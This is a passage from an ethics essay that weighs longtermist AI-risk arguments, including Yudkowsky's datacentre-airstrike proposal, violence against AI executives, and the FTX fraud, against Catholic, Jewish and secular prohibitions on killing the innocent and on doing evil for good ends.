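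The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more intrusive measure in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He worries that some future invention could let a small group destroy civilisation. To prevent this, a government might make everyone wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software would check the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom recognises that the system could help a tyrant and does not recommend building it now.

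The council's list does not mention surveillance, but it does include attempts to "coerce the spirit", which would cover using the tags to punish people for their beliefs. A system that only looked for illegal AI projects or homemade weapons would not obviously break an absolute prohibition. Critics of such a system have to argue that it is unjust or disproportionate, and they have a strong case, since the tags could help bring about the permanent tyranny that longtermists fear.

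### Airstrikes on data centres

In a 2023 article for Time, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war.

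Many readers took this as a call for violence, and some thought he wanted to use nuclear weapons. In a statement reproduced in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, Yudkowsky replied that he opposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should carry out a conventional strike even if the other country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He conceded that attacking a country that had not signed the treaty would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor.

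The deaths of technicians in such a strike could be a side effect, because destroying the chips would stop the training run even if everyone had gone home. The allies could also warn the staff to leave. But if they struck during working hours to kill the engineers, so that the country could not rebuild, the deaths would be a means.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's version of double effect counts against the planner even if he only wanted the engineers out of the way and would have been happy for them to survive. Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves his purpose through their involvement, and here the planner does. The planner's account of his intentions may also be unreliable. The encyclopedia cites experiments by Joshua Knobe showing that people's moral judgements influence whether they call a result intended or a side effect. Someone who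 already supports the strike may be too ready to call the deaths a side effect.

It is less clear that the strike would be permissible in the first place. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that no treaty they knew of allows such an attack and that the raid on Osirak was itself illegal. Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* makes the strike harder for Catholics to defend. The American bishops' conference reports in *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026) that Leo calls just war theory "now outdated", while keeping the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". A country training an AI system has not yet attacked anyone. Yudkowsky would reply that after a superhuman AI attacks, it will be too late for anyone to defend themselves.

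The allies would also need a proportionate reason, which is the fourth condition. Suppose the strike carried a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people, for an expected loss of 10 million lives. If only people now alive count, the strike would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.125 percentage points. If 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, a reduction of one in ten billion is enough. Longtermist arithmetic therefore still enters decisions about foreseen harm through this condition, even under the absolute prohibition.

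The allied leaders would pass Grisez's test of fairness only if they were willing to accept the same danger to their own cities to stop a data centre at home. They would still need some idea of how likely the AI is to kill everyone.

### The precedent of nuclear deterrence

During the Cold War, three of the new natural lawyers considered whether a government may break the prohibition on killing the innocent to prevent a catastrophe. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987) accepted that the West had a duty to oppose the Soviet Union, but concluded that the West must give up its nuclear deterrent even if the Soviets kept theirs.

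Finnis and his co-authors started from what they called common morality, which, as Bishop (1988) explains in *The Crime of Deterrence*, includes absolute prohibitions. Western governments threatened to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviets attacked. The prospect of civilian deaths was supposed to deter the Soviets, so those deaths would not have been a side effect of hitting something else. Finnis and his co-authors argued that anyone who sincerely makes such a threat already intends to kill innocent people if the condition is met. They held that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it, even conditionally. They concluded that deterrence was wrong even if it worked and nobody ever fired a missile.

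Finnis, Boyle and Grisez considered several defenses of nuclear deterrence. One was that the threat might be a bluff. A president could privately decide never to retaliate, but the deterrent also depended on officers and submarine crews who had to be ready to obey, so the president would still be asking them to intend mass killing. Another defense was to threaten only military targets. The three replied that the actual policy kept the threat to cities in reserve.

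Others defended deterrence as a lesser evil than Soviet domination, while some opponents argued that nuclear war would be worse. The authors rejected both comparisons because they thought such different evils could not be measured against each other. They also opposed letting governments keep the weapons while negotiating disarmament, since a government that keeps its deterrent also keeps the intention to use it. They recognised that giving up the deterrent could leave the West at the Soviets' mercy. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* called the book's argument the Catholic case for surrender, and its reviewer expected the argument to dismay anticommunists who shared the authors' approach to ethics.

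The step from threatening to intending is the easiest to dispute. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, if forming it makes the occasion for acting on it less likely. Someone who sincerely threatens retaliation to prevent a war seems different from someone who hopes for the chance to retaliate. But the crews still had to be ready to kill millions of civilians when ordered to, and Kavka's argument does not make that readiness innocent.

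The argument does not condemn a threat to bomb a data centre, since the allies would be threatening machines. But in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky imagines North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, building a data centre in defiance of the ban. He doubts that it would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them". If this means that the United States or China would destroy North Korean cities in return, his plan relies on the kind of threat that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez condemned. The allies could promise to hit only military targets, but the three authors doubted that nuclear states limit their threats in this way.

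Giving up deterrence also did not mean choosing extinction, because deterrence carried its own risk of global nuclear war. The authors' principles would forbid murder even to prevent extinction, but their rejection of deterrence does not show how many people could accept that conclusion.

### Attacks by private citizens

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The accused man appeared in court in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI condemned all violence in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there.

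Killing an AI executive to slow AI development would be intended killing, because his death would be the means. Aquinas would forbid it even if the executive were guilty of recklessly endangering the world, since private citizens have no authority to execute anyone. The attacker also could not claim self-defence in Aquinas's sense, because the killing would not be a use of moderate force to repel an assault.

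Yudkowsky also distinguishes lawful from unlawful force, but for a different reason. He says people can predict and avoid what a well-run state will do to them, but can't predict private violence. He admits lawful force isn't always right or unlawful force always wrong, and says one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. His main argument against attacking AI companies is that it wouldn't work, even for someone who set all morals aside. Other companies would buy the chips and hire the researchers, and stopping 5% of AI research would only delay catastrophe slightly.

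In reply, a reader who had reviewed research on protest estimated an 80% chance that violent protests don't work and only a 40% chance that they backfire. Those estimates would be enough to convince most people not to firebomb a house, but for someone who multiplies small probabilities by 10¹⁷ lives, the remaining 20% chance that violence works could still outweigh everything else. That calculation would rule out violence only if violence made extinction no less likely on balance.

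*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that violence would make matters worse. Frightened executives might speed up their work, governments would have an excuse to suppress the safety movement, and companies might cancel outside audits. These predictions are plausible, but someone could always think their own case was an exception. An absolute prohibition on violence rules out that person's attack regardless of the evidence about its effects.

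### Can side-constraints withstand such large numbers?

Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument doesn't justify atrocities, and other effective altruists have said the same about Yudkowsky's proposal. When his article appeared, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum supported his proposed treaty but warned that it was not an excuse for "terrible naively consequentialist ideas". So longtermists can forbid murder, provided that they treat the prohibition as a real limit, whatever the expected benefits of breaking it.

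*80,000 Hours for the Common Good* doubts that effective altruists can respect absolute prohibitions within their own theory. MacAskill defines effective altruism as compatible with side-constraints, but when he and the philosopher Toby Ord include those constraints in an expected-value calculation, they assign infinite negative value to a violation. A Thomist takes the prohibition on murder to mean that I must not murder. In the calculation, it becomes a judgement that worlds containing murders are infinitely bad, and every realistic future contains murders. If the aim is then to have as few murders as possible, I should commit one to prevent two. This is a good objection to that way of modelling a constraint, but a longtermist can avoid it by ruling out forbidden acts before calculating expected value.

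Many philosophers who accept side-constraints think these constraints give way when enough is at stake, a view called threshold deontology. Walzer defends a version of it, arguing that Britain could justify bombing German cities while it stood alone against the Nazis, but not later in the war, when it was no longer close to defeat. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would reject even that exception.

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If torturing one person is permissible to save 1,000 people but not 999, then one more person in danger makes torture permissible. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander made this kind of objection in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000).

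Longtermism creates a further problem, because its numbers pass any threshold people would normally set. Suppose it is permissible to kill an innocent person to save a million. If expected lives count, and 10¹⁷ are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion meets that threshold. If only the eight billion living people count, the risk must fall by one in 8,000. That is much more demanding, but a desperate and overconfident person could easily believe they had achieved it.

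Threshold deontologists can require good evidence that the killing will prevent the catastrophe and that nothing less will. Walzer's exception also requires the danger to be imminent. An attack on an executive or a laboratory would fail the evidence requirement, since the attacker can't show that other companies would stop the work. Requiring such evidence seems sensible to me, but it means that expected value can't decide when the threshold has been reached. Greaves and MacAskill's exception for side-constraints needs the same restriction, or it will offer little protection in the cases where the stakes are highest on their argument.

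### Would an absolutist let the world perish?

Aquinas's rule forbids killing one innocent person even if doing so were certain to save everyone else and nothing else would. Most people will find that very hard to accept. An absolutist can reply that she is not responsible for a catastrophe in the way that she would be responsible for a murder. This is convincing when a criminal threatens to kill two hostages unless she kills one, but much less so when the catastrophe kills everyone, including the person she refused to kill.

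People making real decisions about AI do not have such certainty. Someone who believes that a murder will save humanity is much more likely to be wrong than right about its effects, and a person who has ruled out murder in advance can't be misled into committing one by that belief. This is a strong reason to treat the prohibition as absolute in practice, though a threshold deontologist can accept this reason too.

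## May a few be sacrificed to save many?

A rule against killing the innocent doesn't settle what to do when somebody else will do the killing, or when a danger is already on its way. Jewish and Christian writers have argued about such cases since antiquity. The questions include whether a group may hand over one of its members to people who will kill him, whether a bystander may redirect a danger from many people towards one, and whether a rescuer who can't reach everybody must go to the larger group. A person can answer no to one and yes to another, so it matters which one a critic of longtermism has in mind. The classic texts don't mention longtermism or AI, so applying them to either is an inference.

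### Handing one person over

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about the year 200, takes up the question first for bread and then for people. A traveller is carrying loaves set aside for priests, who may eat them only if they are ritually pure. A gentile says he will defile all the loaves unless the traveller gives him one. Rabbi Eliezer thinks the traveller should refuse and lose them all, but Rabbi Joshua lets him put one loaf on a rock to save the rest. In the next ruling, Terumot 8:12, gentiles threaten to rape a whole group of women unless they give up one woman. The women may not hand over even one. A note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Terumot.8.4.11* says that everybody accepted this principle, so Rabbi Joshua evidently thought it right to minimise the loss of loaves but not of people. In *Mishnayos Terumos Perek 8 Mishnah 12*, the commentator Bartenura explains that nobody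 may set aside one life for another.

The Tosefta, a companion to the Mishnah, applies the rule to murder. If gentiles stop a group on the road and demand one person to kill, the travellers must refuse, even if the gentiles then kill them all. This does not apply if the gentiles name the person they want, "like Sheba ben Bikhri". Sheba rebelled against King David and took refuge in the town of Abel, which David's general Joab besieged (2 Samuel 20). A wise woman persuaded the townspeople to cut off Sheba's head and throw it to Joab, who then lifted the siege.

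Two third-century rabbis disagreed about what this story proves. Resh Lakish said the group may hand over a named man only if he already deserves death, as the rebel Sheba did. Rabbi Yohanan said it is enough that the enemy has named him. *Sacrificing the Few to Save the Many* (Bleich, 2010) explains Yohanan's reasoning. Members of a group have no right to choose which of them will die. But if the enemy has already chosen, the man will die whether or not they surrender him, and they are not accessories to his death.

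The Jerusalem Talmud then tells of Ulla bar Qoshav, who was wanted by the Roman government and fled to Rabbi Joshua ben Levi in Lydda. Soldiers surrounded the city and threatened to destroy it. The rabbi persuaded Ulla to surrender and handed him over. The prophet Elijah, who used to visit the rabbi, stopped coming. After the rabbi fasted many times, Elijah appeared and asked, "Should I show myself to informers?" The rabbi protested that he had followed the teaching, and Elijah asked whether that was a teaching for the pious. In a commentary on the *Jerusalem Talmud*, Wilfand concludes that the rabbi had kept the law but fallen short of a higher standard.

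Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, sided with Resh Lakish. In *Yessodei HaTorah*, the part of his code on the foundations of the Torah, he rules that if the named man doesn't deserve death, the whole group must die rather than surrender him. Even if he does deserve it, nobody should advise them to hand him over.

Moses ha-Kohen of Lunel, in *Critical Notes on the Mishneh Torah*, could not see the reason for refusing to hand over the man the killers named. The Talmud says you must die rather than commit murder because nobody can know that your blood is redder than your victim's. That makes sense if one of you will survive. But here refusing would not save the named man, because the killers would then kill everyone. Moses thought it better that one should die, though he left the matter open.

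Abraham's *Dilemmas in Matters of Human Life* discusses two answers. One, from the commentary *Lechem Mishneh*, is that the gentiles might change their minds, but this doesn't help if they certainly won't. Abraham himself suggests that the rule is about sanctifying God's name, and that a community must not give in to terror. He therefore doesn't extend it to conjoined twins, and he calls it outrageous to forbid separating them if both will otherwise die. On this reading, the rule hardly applies to an AI catastrophe that happens by accident, since nobody is making demands. Bleich reads the rule more broadly, as forbidding anyone to take even a person's last hours so that others can live out their lives. Bartenura's reason supports Bleich, because it doesn't depend on who is making the threat.

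In the best-known Christian text on the subject, a villain makes the case for sacrifice. In John's gospel, the chief priests fear that Jesus's growing following will provoke the Romans to destroy the Temple and the nation. The high priest Caiaphas replies that it is better for one man to die for the people than for the whole nation to perish (11:50). John treats this as an unwitting prophecy, since Christians believe Jesus's death did save many. But unlike Jesus, who gives up his own life, Caiaphas proposes to give up someone else's. His advice would fail even Rabbi Yohanan's test, because the Romans had not asked for Jesus. He wanted to cause a certain death to prevent a disaster he only predicted, and the Romans destroyed the Temple anyway about forty years later.

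Sixteenth-century Catholic theologians discussed whether a besieged city may hand over an innocent citizen whom the enemy demands. Domingo de Soto, a Spanish Dominican, thought that charity obliged the man to give himself up but that the city may not force him to, just as a rich man ought to give alms although nobody may compel him. The Protestant jurist Hugo Grotius, who reports this view in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), disagreed. He thought that a city too weak to defend the man may abandon him, and that a ruler may compel citizens to do what charity requires. Soto would presumably have let Joshua ben Levi persuade Ulla to surrender himself, but would have objected to forcing him if he had refused.

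### Redirecting a danger

In *Chazon Ish on Sanhedrin #25*, Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), whom most Jews know as the Hazon Ish, imagines an arrow flying towards a crowd. A bystander can deflect it, but it will then kill one person who was not in danger. Karelitz may have had a real case in mind. Jachter writes in *Self Driving Cars* that one of Karelitz's students recorded that a taxi driver from Haifa came to Karelitz after his brakes had failed on a hill. The driver had steered away from a group of people and killed one person instead, and asked whether he had done right.

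The Hazon Ish left the question undecided. He reasoned that deflecting the arrow is by nature an act of rescue in which the one death is incidental, whereas handing a man to bandits is a cruel act that saves the others only incidentally. But he also noted that the person who deflects the arrow kills with his own hands, while the person who surrenders a man leaves the killing to someone else.

Eliezer Waldenberg, who wrote the collection of rulings *Tzitz Eliezer*, held that a bystander may not sacrifice one person to save many. He relied on medieval authorities who said that since nobody can tell whose blood is redder, one should stay passive rather than do wrong with one's own hands. He applied this even when many lives are at stake, so a driver may not swerve away from a crowd into one pedestrian. His argument from ignorance is weak, because if we can't rank people's lives, the natural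 conclusion is that they are equal, which favors saving the crowd. His ruling depends instead on his other premise, that killing is worse than letting people die.

Shaul Yisraeli had to apply that premise in the early 1980s, when a building full of Israeli soldiers collapsed in Tyre, Lebanon. Some survivors were trapped on the upper floors and a larger group on the lower ones. Rescuers could reach the larger group in time only by destroying the upper floors, which would have killed the survivors there. Yisraeli ruled that the rescuers were not allowed to kill, even indirectly, anyone who would otherwise live. They saved the people on the upper floors and did not reach the others in time.

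The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gave secular readers a similar case, in which the driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five workmen towards one. She thought the driver should steer towards the one. A Catholic can reach the same answer by double effect, because the driver does not intend the man's death and would be glad if he jumped clear. Bleich disagrees with both because he considers steering a lethal vehicle at someone who was safe to be killing, whatever the driver hopes for.

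Bleich also argues that the air force may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to protect people on the ground. Jewish law allows someone to kill a "pursuer", a person who is about to kill another, but the passengers aren't pursuing anybody. Another rabbi, Saul Mordecai Arieli, permitted shooting the plane down because the passengers would die in any case. Bleich replies that the same was true of the man the bandits named.

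These rulings could matter if a dangerous AI system spread through a country's computers and the government could stop it only by cutting off the electricity, which would kill some patients on ventilators. If the system would have killed those patients too, they would be like the passengers. If it threatened only other people, the patients would be like the single bystander in the path of the deflected arrow. Waldenberg's principle seems to forbid cutting the power in both cases. Foot's verdict on the tram, or double effect, could allow it. The government would probably have to decide before the rabbis agreed.

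### Choosing whom to rescue

The rabbis who forbid killing one person to save five still hold that numbers can matter. Bleich says that someone who comes upon the victims of an accident must save as many as possible, even if this means abandoning some of them. This differs from killing one to save five because the rescuer chooses whom to save without selecting anyone to die.

But the Hazon Ish seems to limit the duty to save as many people as possible to cases where dividing the help would be useless. The Talmud describes two travellers in a desert, one of whom has enough water for one person to reach safety. Ben Petura says they should share it, although both will then die. Rabbi Akiva says the owner should drink it, because his own life comes first. As Bleich explains, the Hazon Ish infers that Akiva's exception covers only an owner who needs the water himself. If the water belongs to a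 third person who is in no danger, he must divide it equally between the travellers, because each will then live a little longer. The owner of a poison antidote may give it all to one patient, since half a dose helps nobody. On this reading, the owner of the water must let two people die when he could have saved one, which is very hard to accept.

On the Christian side, Anscombe's *Who is Wronged?* (1967), a reply to Foot, defends a doctor who gives a scarce drug to one patient instead of five. The one patient needs the whole supply, and each of the five needs a fifth of it. Foot thought we would feel bound to save the five. Anscombe asks which of the five could complain if the doctor saved the one. Each had a claim that the drug should not go to waste while he needed it, but it was not wasted, because somebody else needed it too. She accepts that "because they are more" is a perfectly good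 reason for saving the five, but argues that a doctor who isn't moved by it does not act badly, provided he has no bad motive, such as contempt for the poor.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, goes further, on secular grounds. If he could save either one stranger or five others, he would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance. He asks for whom five deaths are worse than one, since each of the five loses only his own life. Likewise, he says, many people's mild headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. Objects are different, and losing five equally valuable paintings in a fire is worse than losing one of them. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988) describes Taurek's view as a contrast between losses *to* people, which don't sum, and losses *of* people, which we must not consider because people aren't objects. Rabbi Joshua seems to have had a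 similar contrast in mind when he saved the loaves but not the women, although he was judging a betrayal and Taurek is judging a rescue.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies to one of Taurek's arguments. Taurek says that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and that a third party's duty must be the same as the man's, so a third party need not save the life either. Parfit challenges the claim that the two duties must be the same. The man may favour his arm because it is his, but a third party has no such excuse. Parfit also argues that equality supports saving the greater number: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

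The philosophers Frances Kamm and T.M. Scanlon developed another reply. It starts with one person on each of two rocks, where tossing a coin to decide whom to save is fair. If a second person is added to one of the rocks and the rescuer still tosses a coin, he does exactly what he would have done without the newcomer. Taurek can answer that the newcomer gets an even chance, like everyone else. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show that the newcomer's presence made any difference to the decision.

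Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks a rescuer should toss a coin to choose between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 people, since giving everyone a chance may then be worth more than one extra life. If the choice were between one person and five, he would save the five. This seems right, and it explains why Taurek's view is tempting without implying that a rescuer should treat one and a million alike.

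The answers line up as follows. A dash means that the arguments described above don't cover the question.

| Authority | Handing someone over | Redirecting a threat | Choosing whom to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishnah and Tosefta | Forbidden; the Tosefta excepts a named person | – | – |
| Rabbi Yohanan | Permitted if the enemy names him | – | – |
| Resh Lakish | Permitted only if he is named and deserves death | – | – |
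| Maimonides | As Resh Lakish, but nobody should advise it | – | – |
| Hazon Ish | A cruel act, unlike rescue | Undecided | Divide the help if each person gains by it |
| Waldenberg (*Tzitz Eliezer*) | Forbidden | Forbidden | – |
| Bleich | Forbidden, following Maimonides | Forbidden | Save as many as possible |
| Caiaphas, whom John condemns | Better that one man should die | – | – |
| Soto | The man should go, but the city may not force him | – | – |
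| Grotius | A city too weak to defend him may give him up | – | – |
| Foot | – | The driver should steer towards the one | Save the five |
| Anscombe | – | – | Either choice can be innocent |
| Taurek | – | – | Toss a coin |
| Parfit | – | – | Save the greater number |

### When the many are unidentified, unlikely or not yet conceived

A government that funds AI safety instead of bednets is choosing whom to rescue, not handing anybody over to a killer, though critics can make longtermism sound like the bandits' bargain. *Longtermism and Its Limits* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes the strong view as holding that future people's interests always trump those of the living, and the money for preventing extinction has to come from somewhere. Most of the authorities are far more willing to count lives when the choice is whom to rescue. But the people in their rescue cases are already stranded,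 while the people this government hopes to rescue do not exist yet.

Unidentified victims have troubled Jewish authorities less than identified ones. In the nineteenth century Israel Lipschutz permitted inoculation against smallpox, although he put the chance of catching the disease from it at one in a thousand. If 100,000 people were inoculated, about 100 would fall ill because of it, but nobody would have chosen them. Jachter reports that Rav Reiss, a contemporary rabbi, uses this precedent to permit self-driving cars, which will kill a few people who would otherwise have lived but should prevent many of the 1.25 million road deaths each year.

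In these examples the people at risk also get the protection. *Halakhic Attitudes* (2019) asks the harder question of whether doctors may save the majority with a vaccine that will definitely harm a certain percentage of people. In an essay on vaccination, Bleich (2025) asks how high a death rate must be before nobody may impose the danger on others. An AI company that exposes everyone to a new system needs an answer to the same question.

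A merely possible victim has a weaker claim. Saving a life overrides almost every prohibition in Jewish law, including the ban on working on the Sabbath. But in the eighteenth century Ezekiel Landau, known as the Noda BiYehudah, refused to permit an autopsy merely because it might help some future patient. If such possibilities counted, he argued, doctors could prepare medicines every Sabbath in case somebody fell ill (Bais HaVaad, *Clear and Present Danger*). *Autopsies* (2025) questions the comparison. Judah Leib Graubart wrote when autopsies had become routine and many patients needed the surgery in question, and he concluded that refusing autopsies would cause many deaths (Grossman 2024). He based his judgment on how likely such patients were, not on whether anybody could identify them.

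Governments have even more freedom. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Pikuach Nefesh and Public Funds* describes a "communal" form of life-saving that covers public safety even when there is no sick person at hand. Preventing an AI catastrophe could well count as this kind of life-saving. In any case, Landau's rule only limits when people may break a religious law for a future patient, so it doesn't stop a government from spending money on one.

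A ruling by Rabbi Elyashiv comes closer to the choice between bednets and AI safety. Abraham describes an undercover agent who can save a wounded man only by revealing himself, after which he can no longer prevent attacks. Elyashiv said that the agent should save the man, because no one knows whether the feared attacks will come. Abraham objects that this is how a private person thinks, whereas a government represents all its citizens, who can accept a sacrifice through their representatives. His objection works when a country risks some of its own people to protect the rest, but it works less well for a rich country's aid budget, because the children who would lose their bednets have no elected representatives there.

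A few modern writers weigh AI risk against present need in religious terms. The Wisdom Daily, a Jewish site, discusses whether averting danger from AI or an asteroid should take precedence over relieving hunger and poverty now. It cites Deuteronomy 24:16, which says that parents shall not be put to death for their children, nor children for their parents. The commentary acknowledges that the plain meaning of the verse is that people should answer only for their own crimes. That principle would rule out punishing one generation for another's sake, but it gives no guidance on how a government should divide a budget between them.

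Applying these cases to people not yet conceived is entirely an inference, since the travellers on the road and the soldiers in the building all already exist. The change makes the prohibition on handing someone over stronger. If a group may not surrender one man to save people who are alive and begging for their lives, it certainly may not surrender him to bring more people into existence.

Anscombe's question gives a more exact answer about rescue than a blanket preference for the living. On her view, a child who dies of malaria has no complaint if the money went to protect somebody else who needed it. AI safety work that protects living people meets this condition, even if bednets would save more of them for the same money. The work probably won't avert anything, but that doesn't make it a waste, just as a fire brigade's wages aren't wasted on a night without fires. Protecting people who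 will be born anyway, and whom an AI system would otherwise kill, seems to meet the condition too. But if the only reason for the spending is that more people will then come to exist, the condition isn't met, because only the child needed the money.

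## Did the collapse of FTX discredit expected-value ethics?

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took billions of dollars from his customers while he was the largest funder of longtermist work. Several Christian writers have treated his crime as evidence against the ethics he professed. Some criticise longtermism by name, while others object to effective altruism or utilitarianism in general. Bankman-Fried's case differs from that of Anscombe's doctor, who takes nothing that belongs to the five patients he leaves untreated.

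### The exchange and its founder

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT, interested in animal welfare, when MacAskill suggested that he take a high-paying job and give the money away, according to the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. Before the collapse, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, described him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which aimed to give away at least $100 million a year, partly for work on AI and pandemics.

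FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). Bankman-Fried had told customers that their deposits were safe and separate from the company's own money, but he had directed colleagues to change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. The money went to investments, property, political donations and Alameda's debts.

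A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review it (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

### Double or nothing at 51 to 49

Ten months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). The bet had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

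Bankman-Fried never gave a plain yes. He wanted to assume that the two Earths could not interact, since people might otherwise have colonised the second one anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know the odds. But he had just said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means ranking gambles by expected value alone. When Cowen objected that repeated bets would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that they might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

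If one Earth is worth 1, a single round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, slightly more than refusing. Each further round multiplies the expected stake by 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 Earths. But the chance of winning all ten rounds, which would leave 1,024 Earths, is only 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. Otherwise nothing is left. After a hundred rounds the expected stake is about 7.2 Earths, while the chance that anything exists is about 6 in 10³⁰. Maximizing expected value still means playing another round, because each bet adds 2% to the expected stake.

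Bankman-Fried's arithmetic was correct. Anyone who thinks he should stop playing has to deny either that the second Earth doubles the value of the world or that we should rank gambles by expected value alone. Denying the first only helps if no prize could be twice as good as what we have, since otherwise Cowen could offer a bigger one.

The example is a problem for expected-value reasoning more than for longtermism. Somebody who mainly wants humanity to survive has an obvious reason to turn down a 49% chance of extinction, but longtermists who rank futures by their expected total value have trouble explaining why they would refuse. Better odds don't remove the problem. If every release of a more powerful AI system doubled the value of the world but carried a 1% risk of killing everyone, someone maximising expected value would approve each release, yet after a hundred of them the chance that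 anybody was still alive would be about 37%.

Risk-neutrality is more sensible for an ordinary donor than it was for Bankman-Fried. If you are going to spend the money on yourself, $1 billion for certain is better than a 10% chance of $15 billion, because you would soon run out of useful things to buy. A donor has many more people to help, and so more reason to gamble. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* quotes an introduction to a podcast interview with Bankman-Fried that called this "the totally rational but rarely seen high-risk approach to philanthropy". The reasoning works best when one donor among many is gambling with his own money, because the charities still have the other donors if he loses. By 2022 Bankman-Fried was too large a donor for this to apply, and much of the money was not his.

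At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan recalled testimony by Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, that Bankman-Fried would flip a coin to destroy the world or make it twice as good. Kaplan called him "a man willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life" (Blockworks, *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*). He thought Bankman-Fried had weighed the risk of getting caught against large gains in the same way (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). But Kaplan also remarked that expected value could just as easily be called cost-benefit analysis (Axios, *It haunts me every day*, 2024). Many officials use cost-benefit analysis without committing fraud, so the method alone can't explain what Bankman-Fried did.

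### Does the theory permit fraud?

Maaike Harmsen, a Dutch Reformed theologian, sees an "ends justify the means" mentality in the FTX affair. She argues in Christianity Today's *What Silicon Valley's New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (2024) that Bankman-Fried's long-term moral goals eclipsed the ethics of what he was doing at the time. Crosswalk, an evangelical website, published a blunter version of the charge, that effective altruists believe "a good end justifies any means".

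Greaves and MacAskill had rejected that view before the collapse, since their exception for serious side-constraints dates from 2021. Within days of the collapse, MacAskill publicly condemned any deception of customers. He and the Future Fund's other advisers also resigned. 80,000 Hours, which had held Bankman-Fried up as a positive example, added a note to its interview with him: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

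The charge is fair against a theory that judges acts only by expected value, and Bankman-Fried seems to have held one. He agreed when Cowen called him a fairly pure utilitarian in the style of Jeremy Bentham. Crisis Magazine's *The Utilitarianism of “Effective Altruists”* quotes him writing, in an argument about abortion, that "murder is just a word" and that what matters is the facts that led people to use it. A person can reason the same way about the word "fraud."

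Defenders of expected value can say that Bankman-Fried calculated badly, because a competent calculation would have included the harm to customers, the loss of his own future donations and the damage to every cause he had funded. This is probably true of his fraud, but it doesn't cover every fraud. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions and their lowest population estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves an expected billion lives. If extra money kept doing as much good, $8 billion of stolen money would save 8 billion, and the customers' losses would hardly count. Only damage to the cause itself would be large enough to matter. If exposure would cost AI safety $20 billion in later donations, stealing the $8 billion would have a positive expected value whenever the chance of exposure was below 40%. Whether the calculation justifies the theft therefore depends on how likely the thief is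 to be caught, while a real side-constraint, like Paul's rule against doing evil for good ends, forbids the theft regardless.

The courts treated Bankman-Fried's odds of repaying customers as irrelevant. He argued on appeal that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports the judges' answer that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it. Kaplan had made the same point at the sentencing. Molly White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* records his analogy that a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence for paying it back.

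One of Bankman-Fried's bets did pay off. Alameda had invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, and White says the stake later contributed substantially to repaying FTX's customers.

### Does it corrupt the people who hold it?

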